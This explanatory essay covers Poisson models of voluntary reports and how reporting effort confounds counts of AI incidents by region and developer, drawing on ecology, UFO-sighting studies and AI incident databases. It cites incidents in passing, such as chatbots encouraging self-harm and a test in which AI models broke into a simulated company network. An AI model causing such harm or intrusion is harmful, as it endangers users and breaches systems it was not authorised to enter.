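# Reporting Effort in Poisson Models of Voluntary Reports, and What It Means for Counting AI Incidents by Region and Developer

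## Voluntary reports, Poisson models and AI incident databases

Much of what people know about rare or scattered events comes from spontaneous reports, which someone chose to file or publish without a planned search. A hiker tells a museum about an animal, or a newspaper runs a story about a chatbot that gave dangerous advice. Statisticians often treat such reports as points on a map and fit a Poisson process, a standard model for scattered points, to estimate where the events are common. But the points show where people reported events, which may not be where the events are most common. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Finite-Sample Equivalence in Statistical Models for Presence-Only Data*, reprint a map of koala sightings that cluster along roads and around cities, and suspect that the pattern reflects people's habits more than the koalas'.

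Counts of AI incidents may have the same problem. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or near harm, and public databases now list thousands of them, mostly from news stories. If one country or developer has ten times as many entries as another, its AI systems might fail more often, people might use them more, or journalists and volunteers might watch them more closely. In the last case, a ranking by entries is partly a ranking of attention. Reporting effort is everything that raises or lowers the chance that an event is recorded, and reporting-effort confounding is mistaking a difference in that chance for a difference in events. For AI incidents, the questions are how badly this confounding distorts comparisons between regions and between developers, and what data could correct it.

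### The Poisson process

An inhomogeneous Poisson process describes a random set of points in some region. Its one ingredient is the intensity, written λ(z), which is the expected number of points per unit of area near the location z. "Inhomogeneous" means only that the intensity may differ from place to place. Adding up the intensity over an area A gives the expected number of points there:

Λ(A) = ∫_A λ(z) dz

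The number of points in A then follows a Poisson distribution with mean Λ(A), so the chance of exactly k points is e^(−Λ(A)) · Λ(A)^k / k!. Counts in areas that do not overlap are independent, so once the intensity is known, the count in one valley does not help predict the count in the next. If a forest of 10 square kilometres has an intensity of 0.2 koalas per square kilometre, the expected count is 2, and the chance of finding none is e^(−2), or about 14%.

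Fithian and Hastie also give an equivalent description that is sometimes easier to think with. The total number of points in the region follows a Poisson distribution. Given that total, the points fall independently, and each is more likely to land where λ(z) is high. This description separates how many points there are from where they fall.

To connect the intensity to features of the landscape, ecologists usually write it in log-linear form:

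λ(z) = exp(α + β₁x₁(z) + β₂x₂(z) + …)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are covariates, such as elevation or distance to a road. The exponential keeps the intensity positive and makes the covariates' effects multiply. If x₁ is elevation in hundreds of metres and β₁ is 0.5, every extra hundred metres multiplies the intensity by e^0.5, about 1.65. The covariates can include squares and interactions, so the form is more flexible than it looks. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood sets the constant α so that the fitted intensity adds up to the number of records in the data, so α reflects little besides how many records people collected.

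The "region" in these models can be a finite list of cells, such as countries or AI developers, instead of an area on a map. Each cell then has its own independent Poisson count. Independence is a riskier assumption for countries or developers than for the forest, though. A viral story about a deepfake scam in one country can prompt reporters elsewhere to look for local cases, so several countries' counts rise together.

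Cells also differ in size. When Fithian and Hastie divide a region into pixels, the expected count in a pixel is approximately its area times exp(α + βx). On the log scale, the area becomes an added term, log(area), whose coefficient is fixed at one because twice the area should hold twice as many points. Statisticians call such a term an offset. For countries and developers, exposure replaces area. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for an event to occur, which an analyst might measure in users, conversations or miles driven. With the log of a known exposure as the offset, the rest of the model describes the event rate, the number of events per unit of exposure.

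### Thinning and the three factors

The koala map shows sightings, while a conservation agency cares about koalas. Fithian and Hastie link the two with thinning. Each koala, or each event, has some probability s(z) of entering the data; keep the ones that do and throw away the rest. If events enter independently of one another, what remains is again a Poisson process, with intensity

λ_reports(z) = λ_events(z) × s(z)

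A district with 40 expected events and a 5% reporting probability has 2 expected reports, and so does a district with 4 expected events and a 50% reporting probability. Under the Poisson model, the probability of seeing any given number of reports is also the same in both districts. More years of the same kind of count would therefore not help distinguish them, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

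For AI incidents it helps to split the events themselves into exposure and event rate. The result is an identity with three factors:

expected reports = exposure × event rate × reporting probability

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, say that any raw incident count mixes the same three things. A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Country A has 50 million users of an AI product, 4 harmful events per million users each year and a reporting probability of 10%, which gives 200 events and 20 expected reports. Country B has 10 million users, 10 events per million and a reporting probability of 2%, which gives 100 events and 2 expected reports. The database would show ten times as many incidents in A as in B, although A has only twice as many events and each user in A faces less than half the risk of a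 user in B.

Dividing by population may not correct for this, because population can affect all three factors. A country with more people usually has more users, which raises exposure. Its event rate may also differ. A robotaxi in a crowded city meets more pedestrians per mile, and fraudsters have more reason to clone voices in a widely spoken language, but developers may test their products more carefully for a large market, which would lower the rate. More people can also mean more witnesses and more newsrooms, and a better chance that any given failure is reported.

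Suppose, for simplicity, that exposure grows as population to the power a, the event rate as population to the power b, and the reporting probability as population to the power c. Expected reports then grow as population to the power a + b + c, and a regression of log reports on log population estimates only that sum. A slope of 1.2 could mean that larger countries have more failures per user (a = 1, b = 0.2, c = 0) or that their failures are more likely to be reported (a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.2). Dividing reports by population removes the first exponent if a = 1, but the result still depends on b + c.

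### What the databases count

The third factor depends on the database as much as on what happens in the world, because databases differ in how they find incidents and in what counts as one incident.

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone may submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide what to do with it. The pool of contributors is small. Writing in mid-2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions over the database's life, of which 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932, or 84%. According to the researchers' correspondence with the AIID, most contributors submit what they happen to read, and some also run keyword alerts or search in other languages.

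*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a submission to have a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. An event fails the but-for test of causation if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. An event counts as near harm only if luck or outside help prevented the harm. For example, a robot moving dangerously qualifies if a worker cuts its power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

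One AIID incident is one event or one traceable episode, however many articles describe it. A later lawsuit over the same event counts as another report under the same incident number. This limits duplicates, but entries differ enormously in size. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could treat the scandal as one incident or treat each family's case as its own. Mengesha and colleagues had the same difficulty when they searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, but because a couple of them summarised whole patterns of use, their software estimated that the 12 covered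 between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

The AIID had over 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote. By the end of July 2026 its numbering had reached 1618, although the count of live records can be lower because editors retire duplicate numbers. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new numbers for May to July, over a third more than the 109 he listed for February to April. The increase partly reflects a search of older coverage by Atherton, who edits the database. After noticing manipulated media around Kosovo's election, he worked backwards through the local press, and about 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. Most of those events had already been in the local news and entered the database because he looked for them. He warns against taking such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country or involves a company.

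The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is almost fully automated. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs it on data from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event into clusters. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model discards clusters that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then process the individual articles and can change the initial classification. Another model writes the summary and fills in details such as the country, and a separate check merges similar entries.

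The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) uses a wider definition than the AIID in that it includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Some hazards are far from any harm, such as a forecast of collapsing asset prices and a plan to put a data centre in orbit, both among the entries for 1 December 2026. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 AIM entries in mid-2026, of which 5,312 were hazards. At the start of December, AIM held about 19,533 entries, up from 18,712 a month earlier, or about 27 new entries a day.

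AIM also splits events that the AIID would keep whole. It attaches new articles to an entry for only four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues saw this effect in their self-harm search, where a set of AIM entries for the United States gave 77 full matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots and suicide, three individual cases remained. The same cleaning reduced the 2024 matches from eight to one. The apparent growth was therefore nearly tenfold before cleaning and threefold after it, but the numbers are too small to give either ratio much weight. The OECD describes AIM as a monitor of media discourse, so its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* treats changes in the data as shifts in each theme's share of coverage, which seems the right way to read them.

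The AIAAIC Repository and the MIT AI Incident Tracker often appear alongside these collections. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) indexes similar public reports by its own methods, and its name covers controversies and plain automation as well as AI harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the tracker takes all its incidents, 1,600 of them, from the AIID and uses a language model to classify them by type of risk, severity and other attributes. A regional pattern that appears in both the AIID and the tracker should therefore count as a single finding.

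The tracker's labels also add some noise. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Severity ratings from several language models agreed with the reviewers' eventual consensus at least that well. This is encouraging for the use of models, but counts of "severe" incidents remain rather uncertain.

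### From an event to an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass through to reach a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. AIID Incident 1476, for example, concerns a woman whom Maryland police wrongfully arrested in June 2021, allegedly based on a facial recognition lead. The entry dates from the summer of 2026, five years later, and a similar arrest might never reach the database.

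A wrongful arrest is easy to detect because the person arrested knows that something has gone wrong, whereas a loan applicant marked down by a scoring model may never find out. Attributing the arrest to software is harder, because the case looks like ordinary mistaken identity unless the police mention the software. A record of the software's part in the arrest must then survive in a police file or court document and reach a lawyer or journalist who is willing to make it public. A confidential settlement could still keep it from becoming public.

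Even if a local newspaper prints the story, an AIID contributor must still find the article and submit it, or Event Registry must cover that newspaper and identify the story as being about AI. The event must also fit the database's scope. If the police would have arrested the same person on other evidence, the event fails the AIID's but-for test and the editors should leave it out.

The pass rates along this path multiply because each filter acts only on what the earlier ones let through. If each of six filters passes 80% of what reaches it, 262 of 1,000 such arrests remain at the end. If each passes 50%, 16 remain. The first group ends up with about seventeen times as many entries, although its pass rate at each filter is only 1.6 times as high. A pass rate 1.2 times as high at every filter roughly triples the final count. The filters need not be independent for this calculation to hold,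 as long as each percentage refers to the events that have passed all earlier filters.

In practice the same events tend to get the advantages, because factors such as language, money and press interest matter at several filters. Mengesha and colleagues rank a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States among the events most likely to be included. They put a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language near the bottom. In that example, no claimant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender replaces the system before anyone has identified the pattern. Atherton and McGregor also expect the AIID to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting. They advise researchers not to present its counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure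 and a clear account of coverage bias.

The funnel simplifies by giving each event one chance to pass each filter, when a famous event has many. If a contributor has an independent 10% chance of noticing each article, an event with thirty articles has about a 96% chance of being captured. Coverage beyond that adds little to the AIID's count, because extra articles about an event go into its existing entry.

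In AIM, extra coverage of the same event can produce more entries, so the third factor there is better read as the average number of entries per event, which can exceed one. Two entries for 1 December 2026 are a likely example. One, filed under Canada, describes an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks. The other, filed under the United Kingdom, combines what appears to be the same breach with a British test in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network.

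## What report data alone can and cannot separate

The filters between an event and a database entry combine into one reporting probability for each country, developer or patch of forest. People rarely observe that probability directly, so estimating it from the reports would be convenient. Whether this can work depends on the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each possible setting of a model's unknowns. Two settings are non-identifiable if they give every possible dataset the same probability, like the earlier districts with 40 and 4 expected events.

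### The likelihood of a set of reports

Suppose a region has n reports at locations z₁, …, zₙ. Write Λ for the expected total, which is the integral of λ_events(z) s(z) over the region. The likelihood is the Poisson probability of n reports times the density of each report's location, λ_events(zᵢ) s(zᵢ) / Λ. The powers of Λ cancel, which leaves

L = (1/n!) · exp(−∫ λ_events(z) s(z) dz) · ∏ᵢ λ_events(zᵢ) s(zᵢ)

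The event intensity and the reporting probability s(z) appear in L only as a product, both in the integral and at each report. *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability* (Mottier, Lang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same observation. Changing both without changing their product leaves L unchanged. The only restriction is that s(z) cannot exceed one, so the expected number of events must be at least the expected number of reports.

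Most models add more structure, and some of it helps. The simplest choice is the log-linear form for both processes, which statisticians also call a log link. Let x be a covariate that affects only events, w one that affects only reporting, and v one that affects both:

log λ_events(z) = α + βx(z) + β_v v(z)

log s(z) = γ + δw(z) + δ_v v(z)

Adding the two lines gives the log intensity of reports:

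log λ_reports(z) = (α + γ) + βx(z) + δw(z) + (β_v + δ_v)v(z)

Report data can determine β and δ, but only the sum of the intercepts and the sum of the shared covariate's coefficients. Fithian, Elith and colleagues (2014), in *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models*, use trees as an example. Doubling the abundance of trees adds log 2 to α, and halving the chance of recording each tree subtracts log 2 from γ, so doing both leaves the distribution of the records unchanged. At best, report data reveal relative intensity, for example that one hillside has three times as many trees as another, but not how many trees either has.

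Comparing countries or developers requires only relative intensity, so losing the intercept may not matter much. The shared covariate is a bigger problem because β_v measures relative intensity. Suppose reports rise by 50% with each one-unit increase in v. Events might rise by 50% while the reporting probability stays the same, or events might fall by half while the reporting probability triples. In a model of unexplained aerial sightings in France, population density could affect both events and reporting. Regression software will report a coefficient and standard error for v, but the output won't show that this coefficient is the sum of v's coefficients for events and reporting.

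### Two worlds with the same reports

Suppose delivery robots have accidents in a town and in the countryside around it. The table describes two worlds in which this could happen.

| | Events per km² | Reporting probability | Reports per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| World one, town | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |
| World one, countryside | 2 | 1% | 0.02 |
| World two, town | 20 | 1% | 0.2 |
| World two, countryside | 2 | 1% | 0.02 |

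The reports have the same distribution whether the town has ten times as many accidents as the other place, or accidents are equally common in both and the town has more witnesses.

Collecting more reports makes a wrong estimate of the accident ratio look more certain. If the figures in the table are for one year, the expected counts from 100 km² of each kind of land are 20 reports from the town and 2 from the countryside. If the actual counts match these, the estimated ratio is 10, with a 95% interval from about 2.3 to 43. With a hundred times as much data, the interval shrinks to between 8.7 and 11.6. Both intervals are correct for the ratio of reports, but in world one neither contains the true ratio of accidents, which is 1.

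Learning the reporting probability in one place does not determine the intensity elsewhere. If an audit found that 10% of the town's accidents reach the database, the town's intensity would be 2 per km², but the countryside's could still be anything from 0.02 per km² upwards.

### Elevation and roads

Report data are more informative when different covariates drive occurrence and reporting. Fithian and Hastie suppose that koala numbers depend only on elevation and that reporting depends only on distance to roads. An analyst who includes both covariates can then recover the effect of elevation, even though sightings cluster along roads. But the analyst cannot tell from sightings alone whether koalas avoid roads.

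Suppose, for example, that high ground has 3 koalas per km² and low ground has 1, and that people report 10% of the koalas near roads and 2% of the others. Reports then come to 0.3 and 0.1 per km² near roads, and 0.06 and 0.02 away from them. High ground has three times as many reports per km² in both settings, because the reporting probability is the same at both elevations and cancels out. Land near roads has five times as many reports per km² at either elevation, but the same difference could arise if koalas were half as common near roads and people were ten times as likely to report them there.

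The word "only" matters in this example because if koala-spotters also liked hilltops, elevation would be a shared covariate and its coefficient would again be a sum. We cannot tell from the reports alone which case applies. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) notes that its own model cannot be used by itself to determine whether a covariate affects the events or the reporting. The remedies it gives are to include some counts that are known to be complete, or to use informative prior distributions, which build in outside beliefs about the reporting probability. Its tuberculosis application uses informative priors.

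Even when a model has the right covariates in the right places, correlation between them makes the estimates less precise. If high ground is usually far from roads, few sightings come from the informative combinations, such as high ground beside a road. In ordinary regression with two covariates, a correlation of r multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1/(1 − r²), and Poisson regression behaves roughly the same. A correlation of 0.9 multiplies the variance by about 5. A correlation of 0.99 multiplies it by about 50, so the analyst needs about 50 times as many records for the same precision, and if the correlation is perfect, no number of records can separate the two effects.

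Reporting effort often correlates strongly with environmental variables because people respond to the same landscape as other species do. In southeastern Australia, most people live near the coast, and many climate variables also change with distance from the coast. Fithian and colleagues found that reporting effort there was almost perfectly confounded with the daily temperature range. They recommend pooling the records with data from planned surveys, even if only a small amount is available.

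The adjustment can also fail if the model uses the wrong form for a variable's effect. Suppose reporting falls with the square of the distance to a city, but the analyst includes only the distance. If rainfall also varies with the squared distance, the rainfall coefficient will include part of the effect of distance on reporting. More data will not remove this bias. Fithian and Hastie warn that adjusting with a misspecified model could, in perverse cases, make the bias worse than not adjusting at all.

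If an analyst leaves out the reporting covariates altogether, the event coefficients stay unbiased only under the stricter condition that the causes of detection are independent of the causes of abundance, according to *Nondetection sampling bias in marked presence-only data* (Hefley, Tyre and colleagues, 2013). Since an analyst can seldom know that the list of covariates is complete, they suggest assuming by default that detection has distorted the results. Their correction weights each record by one over its detection probability, which has to come from another dataset.

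Planned surveys often have that extra information. In distance sampling, an observer follows a fixed line, called a transect, and the chance of seeing an animal falls with distance from it. Collins, Schliep and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing spatial point processes degraded by displacement and imperfect detection*, point out that only one of the two processes can have a free intercept. Surveyors usually assume that they see every animal on the line itself, which fixes the reporting probability there at one. If the model can also distinguish the decline with distance from the effects of the abundance covariates, it can estimate absolute numbers. AI incident databases have no obvious equivalent of the transect, a place where every event is known to become a record.

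### Replacing the log link with a logit link

A log link is slightly wrong for a probability because exp(γ + δw) can exceed one. A logit link avoids this by setting s = e^u / (1 + e^u), where u = γ + δw. The log intensity of reports becomes

log λ_reports = α + βx + u − log(1 + e^u)

The last term makes the relationship between reports and effort nonlinear, so the effect of extra effort depends on how much people already report. Suppose extra effort doubles the odds of reporting. Where people already report 50% of events, reporting rises to 67%, so the number of reports rises by a third. Where they report 1%, the number of reports nearly doubles. The size of the increase is therefore a clue to how much people were already reporting.

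Mottier and colleagues prove that both intercepts and the reporting coefficient are identifiable from report data alone if the event intensity is constant and reporting depends on one covariate with at least four distinct values. If the reporting probability is also constant, the expected report rate is the same everywhere, and the intercepts are identifiable only in combination.

When reporting is rare, the logit model is nearly the same as the log model, because log(1 + e^u) is only about 0.01 even at a reporting probability of 1%. Doubling the odds multiplies reports by 1.998 from a starting probability of 0.1% and by 1.980 from 1%, yet these starting points imply a tenfold difference in the number of events. Telling them apart at the usual 95% standard would take roughly 200,000 reports, about a hundred times as many as the AIID has incidents, even if the analyst already knew that the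 low-effort and high-effort places had equal event intensities. The logit curve would also have to be accurate to within a fraction of one per cent, and there is no reason to expect reporting by journalists and volunteer editors to follow it that closely.

Very low reporting probabilities are normal in ecology. Fithian and colleagues used survey data to estimate that the plant records in their study captured about 3 in 1,000 individuals near Sydney and about 3 in 10 million in rugged inland areas.

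The logit link has another weakness when the same covariates appear in both processes. Papadopoulos and Santos Silva (2012), in *Identification issues in some double-index models for non-negative data*, describe a problem that arises whenever the mean is an exponential times a logit probability. It comes from a short identity:

e^u / (1 + e^u) = e^u × [1 / (1 + e^u)]

The bracket on the right is the probability that an event goes unreported, which is also a logit probability with −u in place of u. So if the first model has coefficients β for events and δ for reporting, a second model with β + δ for events and −δ for reporting fits exactly as well. Where the first model has a reporting probability of 1%, the second has 99% and about a hundredth as many events.

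Suppose national income has a coefficient of 0.2 for AI incidents and 0.5 for reporting. In the second model, the coefficients are 0.7 and −0.5, so income appears to increase incidents sharply and reduce reporting. An analyst who is confident that richer countries report more can reject the second model, but that confidence has to be based on information other than the counts.

### Simulations with up to twenty years of reports

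Reports often accumulate for years while observers move around, and this movement might help separate the two processes. Mottier and colleagues tested the idea with simulated animals on a square map. Two environmental covariates, which stayed the same for 20 years, determined where the animals lived. A third covariate described where observers were active and changed every year. The probability of reporting was about 3% where the observer covariate was average. The expected number of reports per year ranged from about 100 to almost 700.

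They ran three scenarios. The reporting intercept stayed constant over the years in one and varied a little from year to year in the other two, one of which also kept the observers' activity steadier. For each scenario they generated 500 datasets and fitted the logit model to 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 years of each. The single-year fits used the year with the highest reporting probability, which was the most favorable case for them.

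The main comparison was between two ways of estimating the yearly reporting intercepts. One version of the model estimated each year's intercept independently. The other used partial pooling, which treats the intercepts as draws from a common distribution and so pulls them towards a shared average. Both versions left the yearly event intercepts free.

With partial pooling, the model estimated the slopes well, and their 95% intervals contained the true value more than 90% of the time. More years of data also improved the intercept estimates in two of the three scenarios, mostly in the first five to ten years. In the third, the single-year fit was already fairly good, so there was less room for improvement. The intercepts stayed much less accurate than the slopes. The event and reporting intercepts had errors in opposite directions, as expected when the data mostly determine their sum. In some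 cases, longer series made the intercept intervals less reliable because the intervals narrowed while the bias remained.

Without pooling, the model still estimated the ecological slopes well but estimated the intercepts poorly. Some intercepts had biases of more than 100%, and their 95% intervals contained the true value less than half the time. So the extra years improved the intercept estimates mainly because the pooled model also assumed that reporting levels were similar from year to year.

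That assumption was true in the simulations, where the reporting intercepts were either constant or scattered around a fixed average, but it looks doubtful for AI incidents. Atherton's search of older Kosovan coverage, for example, raised reporting for one country over one summer. If contributors and automated tools get steadily better at finding incidents, a pooled model will probably attribute part of the resulting rise in reports to a rise in incidents.

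Mottier and colleagues also fitted the model to 15 years of sightings of coypus, large invasive rodents, in southern France. They measured observer activity by the density of other people's records of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles. The slopes made ecological sense, with more coypus in warmer places and near water. The yearly intercepts for events and reporting had wide intervals and generally moved in opposite directions. When the researchers fitted each year separately, the event intercepts often differed markedly from those in the joint model, and the intervals rarely overlapped. Pooling made almost no difference here, unlike in the simulations. I would not infer a trend in the coypu population from these intercepts.

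A good fit would not show which world is the real one, because standard diagnostics compare the model with the reports, and worlds one and two would pass or fail every such test together. A more flexible model does not help much. The researchers tried a log-Gaussian Cox process, which adds a random surface to the log intensity to absorb patterns that the covariates miss, but someone still has to decide whether that surface describes coypus or observers. For the coypu data, the results were similar to those from the simpler model.

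### One total per country or developer

Published counts of AI incidents often come as one total per country or per developer. Let N_c be the number of reports for country c, E_c its exposure, a_c the log of its event rate and g_c the log of its reporting probability. The Poisson model is

N_c ~ Poisson(E_c · exp(a_c + g_c))

Models often allow for national differences by giving each country a separate effect, known as a fixed effect. Here that effect can estimate only the sum a_c + g_c, and its best-fitting value is log(N_c / E_c). The model reproduces every total exactly but contains no information beyond the reports per user. With 30 countries there are 30 counts and 60 unknowns, or 90 if exposure is also unknown.

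For countries A and B in the earlier example, the fitted rates would be 0.4 and 0.2 reports per million users. Correcting for exposure reduces the ratio of A to B from ten to two, but A still ranks higher even though B has the higher event rate.

Covariates could replace the separate effects only if they meet the conditions from the koala example. The share of people who speak English could measure reporting effort, since AIID contributors mostly read English. But it may also affect the event rate, because a chatbot's safety training may work less well in other languages. For developers, press attention raises the reporting probability, but the most famous companies tend to have the most users and the widest range of products. The number of countries or developers also limits the analysis. Thirty countries with correlated covariates are a small dataset, even if the totals include thousands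 of incidents.

Report counts can support some narrower comparisons, such as how one country's event rate changed between two years. If the country's reporting probability is the same in both years, it cancels out of the ratio of the two counts. If exposure is also known, dividing that ratio by the ratio of exposures gives the relative change in the event rate. A burst of searching for incidents by one editor in either year is enough to break the assumption of constant reporting.

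Report data can also show how the mix of incidents differs between countries. Suppose country A has 40 reported deepfake scams and 10 reported robotaxi crashes, while B has 4 of each. If each country's reporting effort scales its reports of both kinds of incident by the same factor, scams are four times as common relative to crashes in A as in B. Fithian and colleagues make a similar assumption across plant species, on the grounds that sampling bias depends more on the observers than on the plants. The assumption may be less plausible for AI, because a country could require companies to report robotaxi crashes but rely on newspapers to report scams. Even if it holds, the reports would not be enough to tell which country has more incidents per user.

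### News waves and extra variance

All these calculations assume that reports are independent. Warton and Shepherd (2010) note in *Poisson Point Process Models Solve the "Pseudo-Absence Problem" for Presence-Only Data* that, in a model of sightings, this assumption applies to the records, not the organisms. They considered it reasonable for their own data, 721 records of a tree species that park rangers had made over 35 years in 86,000 km². News reports of AI incidents influence one another much more, as in the earlier example of the viral deepfake story.

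Suppose a country has 100 reports in a year. Under the Poisson model, the standard error is the square root of 100, or 10, and an approximate 95% interval for the expected count runs from 80 to 120. If the reports instead came in 20 independent waves of five, the number of waves has a standard error of about 4.5, so the number of reports has a standard error of about 22, and the interval should run from 56 to 144. With reports arriving in waves like these, ordinary Poisson regression would make many differences between countries look significant when they could easily be due to chance.

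Statisticians call variance beyond the Poisson level overdispersion. The quasi-Poisson method assumes that the variance is φ times the mean, estimates φ from the scatter around the fitted values, and multiplies every standard error by √φ. For waves of five reports, φ is 5. In a regression of the number of papers by 915 biochemists, Rodríguez's *Models for Count Data with Overdispersion* estimates φ at 1.83, which increases the standard errors by 35%. In *Quasi-Poisson vs. Negative Binomial Regression*, Ver Hoef and Boveng (2007) estimated φ at 25.9 for aerial counts of harbour seals, so the standard errors were about five times the Poisson ones. They mention seals acting as a group and unmeasured covariates as likely causes.

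The quasi-Poisson method leaves the estimates unchanged. In the town and countryside example with the larger dataset, setting φ to 5 widens the interval for the ratio from 8.7–11.6 to about 7.2–13.8. The wider interval still excludes 1, the true ratio of accidents in world one, and with more data it would again narrow around 10. Rodríguez cautions that the method treats all lack of fit as random error, so anyone using it needs to be confident that the rest of the model is right.

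A negative binomial model can change the estimates because it lets the variance grow with the square of the mean, and so weights large and small counts differently. For the seals, Ver Hoef and Boveng estimated the effect of one survey date as 1.17 under the quasi-Poisson model and almost 2.45 under the negative binomial. But this reweighting doesn't correct for reporting, because both models still estimate the expected number of reports.

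Unmeasured reporting effort can cause both extra variance and bias. The teaching notes *Negative binomial regression* explain that an omitted variable adds variance if it is independent of the included variables and causes confounding if it is correlated with one of them. Allowing for overdispersion is appropriate in the first case. For AI incidents, a random burst of press interest would mostly add variance. A lasting tendency for journalists to cover American companies more closely would bias the coefficient for American companies, and a wider standard error would not correct that bias.

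With one total per country and a separate effect for each, the model fits every total exactly, leaving no residual scatter from which to estimate φ. Monthly counts would show the waves and allow more realistic intervals, but each country's monthly average would still combine its event rate with its reporting probability.

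## Models of unexplained aerial sightings

Reports of strange lights and objects in the sky are a difficult case for a Poisson model because nobody has an independent count of what was there to see. Researchers in France and the United States have modelled them anyway, and several have read the coefficients as evidence about what was in the sky. Laurent, Thomas-Agnan and Vaillant (2015), in *Spatial Point Pattern Analysis of the Unidentified Aerial Phenomena in France*, fitted the log-linear model to sixty years of French cases and included a control for people's willingness to report. Their study therefore shows how much such a control can achieve.

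### The French cases

A French witness can report a sighting to the gendarmerie, one of the country's police forces, by filling in a detailed questionnaire. GEIPAN, an office of the French space agency, then investigates and classifies the case. Laurent and colleagues used 1,969 cases from mainland France between 1951 and 2013. Investigators had identified 237 with certainty and 581 with fair confidence, and had too little information to judge another 770. The remaining 381, or 19.5%, stayed unexplained after investigation, and only these were points in the model. If several people saw the same thing, the researchers counted it once and placed it at the centre of the witnesses' positions.

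They divided the country into 9,480 pixels, each about 7.5 km across, and gave every pixel a value for eight covariates: the log of population density, sunshine, the percentages of wetland and forest, and the densities of contaminated land, nuclear sites, airports and fully explained cases. They gave reasons for including most of these. For example, people mistake aircraft for something stranger, and a clear sky makes any object easier to see. The list of 102 nuclear sites came from an anti-nuclear campaign's map and included uranium mining residues and waste stores as well as power stations. They converted sites into densities by smoothing, so that each site counted most at its own location and less with distance. A nuclear site still added slightly to the density 50 km away.

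After fitting the full model, they removed the least significant covariate, refitted, and repeated. Explained cases went first (p = 0.41), then sunshine (0.35), forest (0.22), airports (0.11) and wetland (0.12). Three covariates remained:

log λ = −9.680 + 0.541 · log(population density) + 2.40 · (contaminated land) + 247.08 · (nuclear sites)

### Reading the coefficients

The covariate is the logarithm of population density, so its coefficient acts as an exponent. A place that is ten times as dense has 10^0.541, or about 3.5, times as many reports per km², but only about 0.35 times as many per person. Reports also rose more slowly than density in the raw figures. Areas with more than 2,000 people per km² had about 19 times as many unexplained cases per km² as areas with 50 or fewer, although they were at least 40 times as dense.

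The nuclear coefficient is much larger than 0.541 only because nuclear sites enter the model as a number per km², and these numbers are tiny. In the researchers' example pixel, which has about 250 people per km², population multiplies the intensity by 19.83, contaminated land by 1.09 and nuclear sites by 1.17. The population figure is relative to a place with one person per km², which somewhat exaggerates population's importance. Relative to the median pixel, with 45 people per km², it is about 2.5. A single nuclear site raises the fitted intensity by about 10% at its own location, and by less further away.

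Laurent and colleagues call the link to nuclear sites "surprisingly high", citing its p-value of 0.00013. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true coefficient were zero and the rest of the model were correct. It does not measure the strength of the link, because a modest effect has a tiny p-value if its standard error is small enough. The 95% interval for the effect at the example pixel runs from 8% to 26%.

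The p-value also depends on the cases being independent, and the fitted model left several clusters unexplained, including one along the Belgian border. If clustering made the variance four times the Poisson value, the standard error would double and the p-value would rise to about 0.06. A few places may also strongly influence the result, since only about eight cases lay within 20 km of more than five nuclear sites. The stepwise removal is less concerning because the nuclear coefficient was almost the same in the full model.

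Even a precise coefficient would not show that nuclear sites cause sightings. Guards and residents near a nuclear plant may watch the sky more closely, or may be more willing to report a light that people elsewhere would ignore. The sites may also be a proxy for something that population density doesn't capture, such as industry with many night-shift workers. The same is true of contaminated land, which the researchers acknowledge is correlated with population density.

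### The control for willingness to report

Laurent and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They used the density of fully explained cases as a proxy for willingness to report, reasoning that areas where people talk more freely about what they see should have more explained cases as well as more unexplained ones. This density was strongly related to the unexplained cases on its own, but it was not significant with the other covariates in the model, and they dropped it.

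That result does not rule out confounding by reporting effort. The 237 explained cases are spread over 540,000 km², so even after smoothing, the density at a typical location depends on only about two cases. If explained cases were equally likely everywhere in France, chance alone would make the smoothed density vary by about two-thirds of its average. Such random error in a covariate usually pulls its coefficient towards zero. The researchers could have reduced this error by also using the other two classes, for a total of 1,588 cases.

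The estimate is also too imprecise to exclude a substantial effect. If one area has 0.001 more explained cases per km² than another, a difference of more than twice the national average, the 95% interval runs from 9% fewer unexplained cases to 25% more. The upper end is larger than the estimated effect of nuclear sites at the example pixel.

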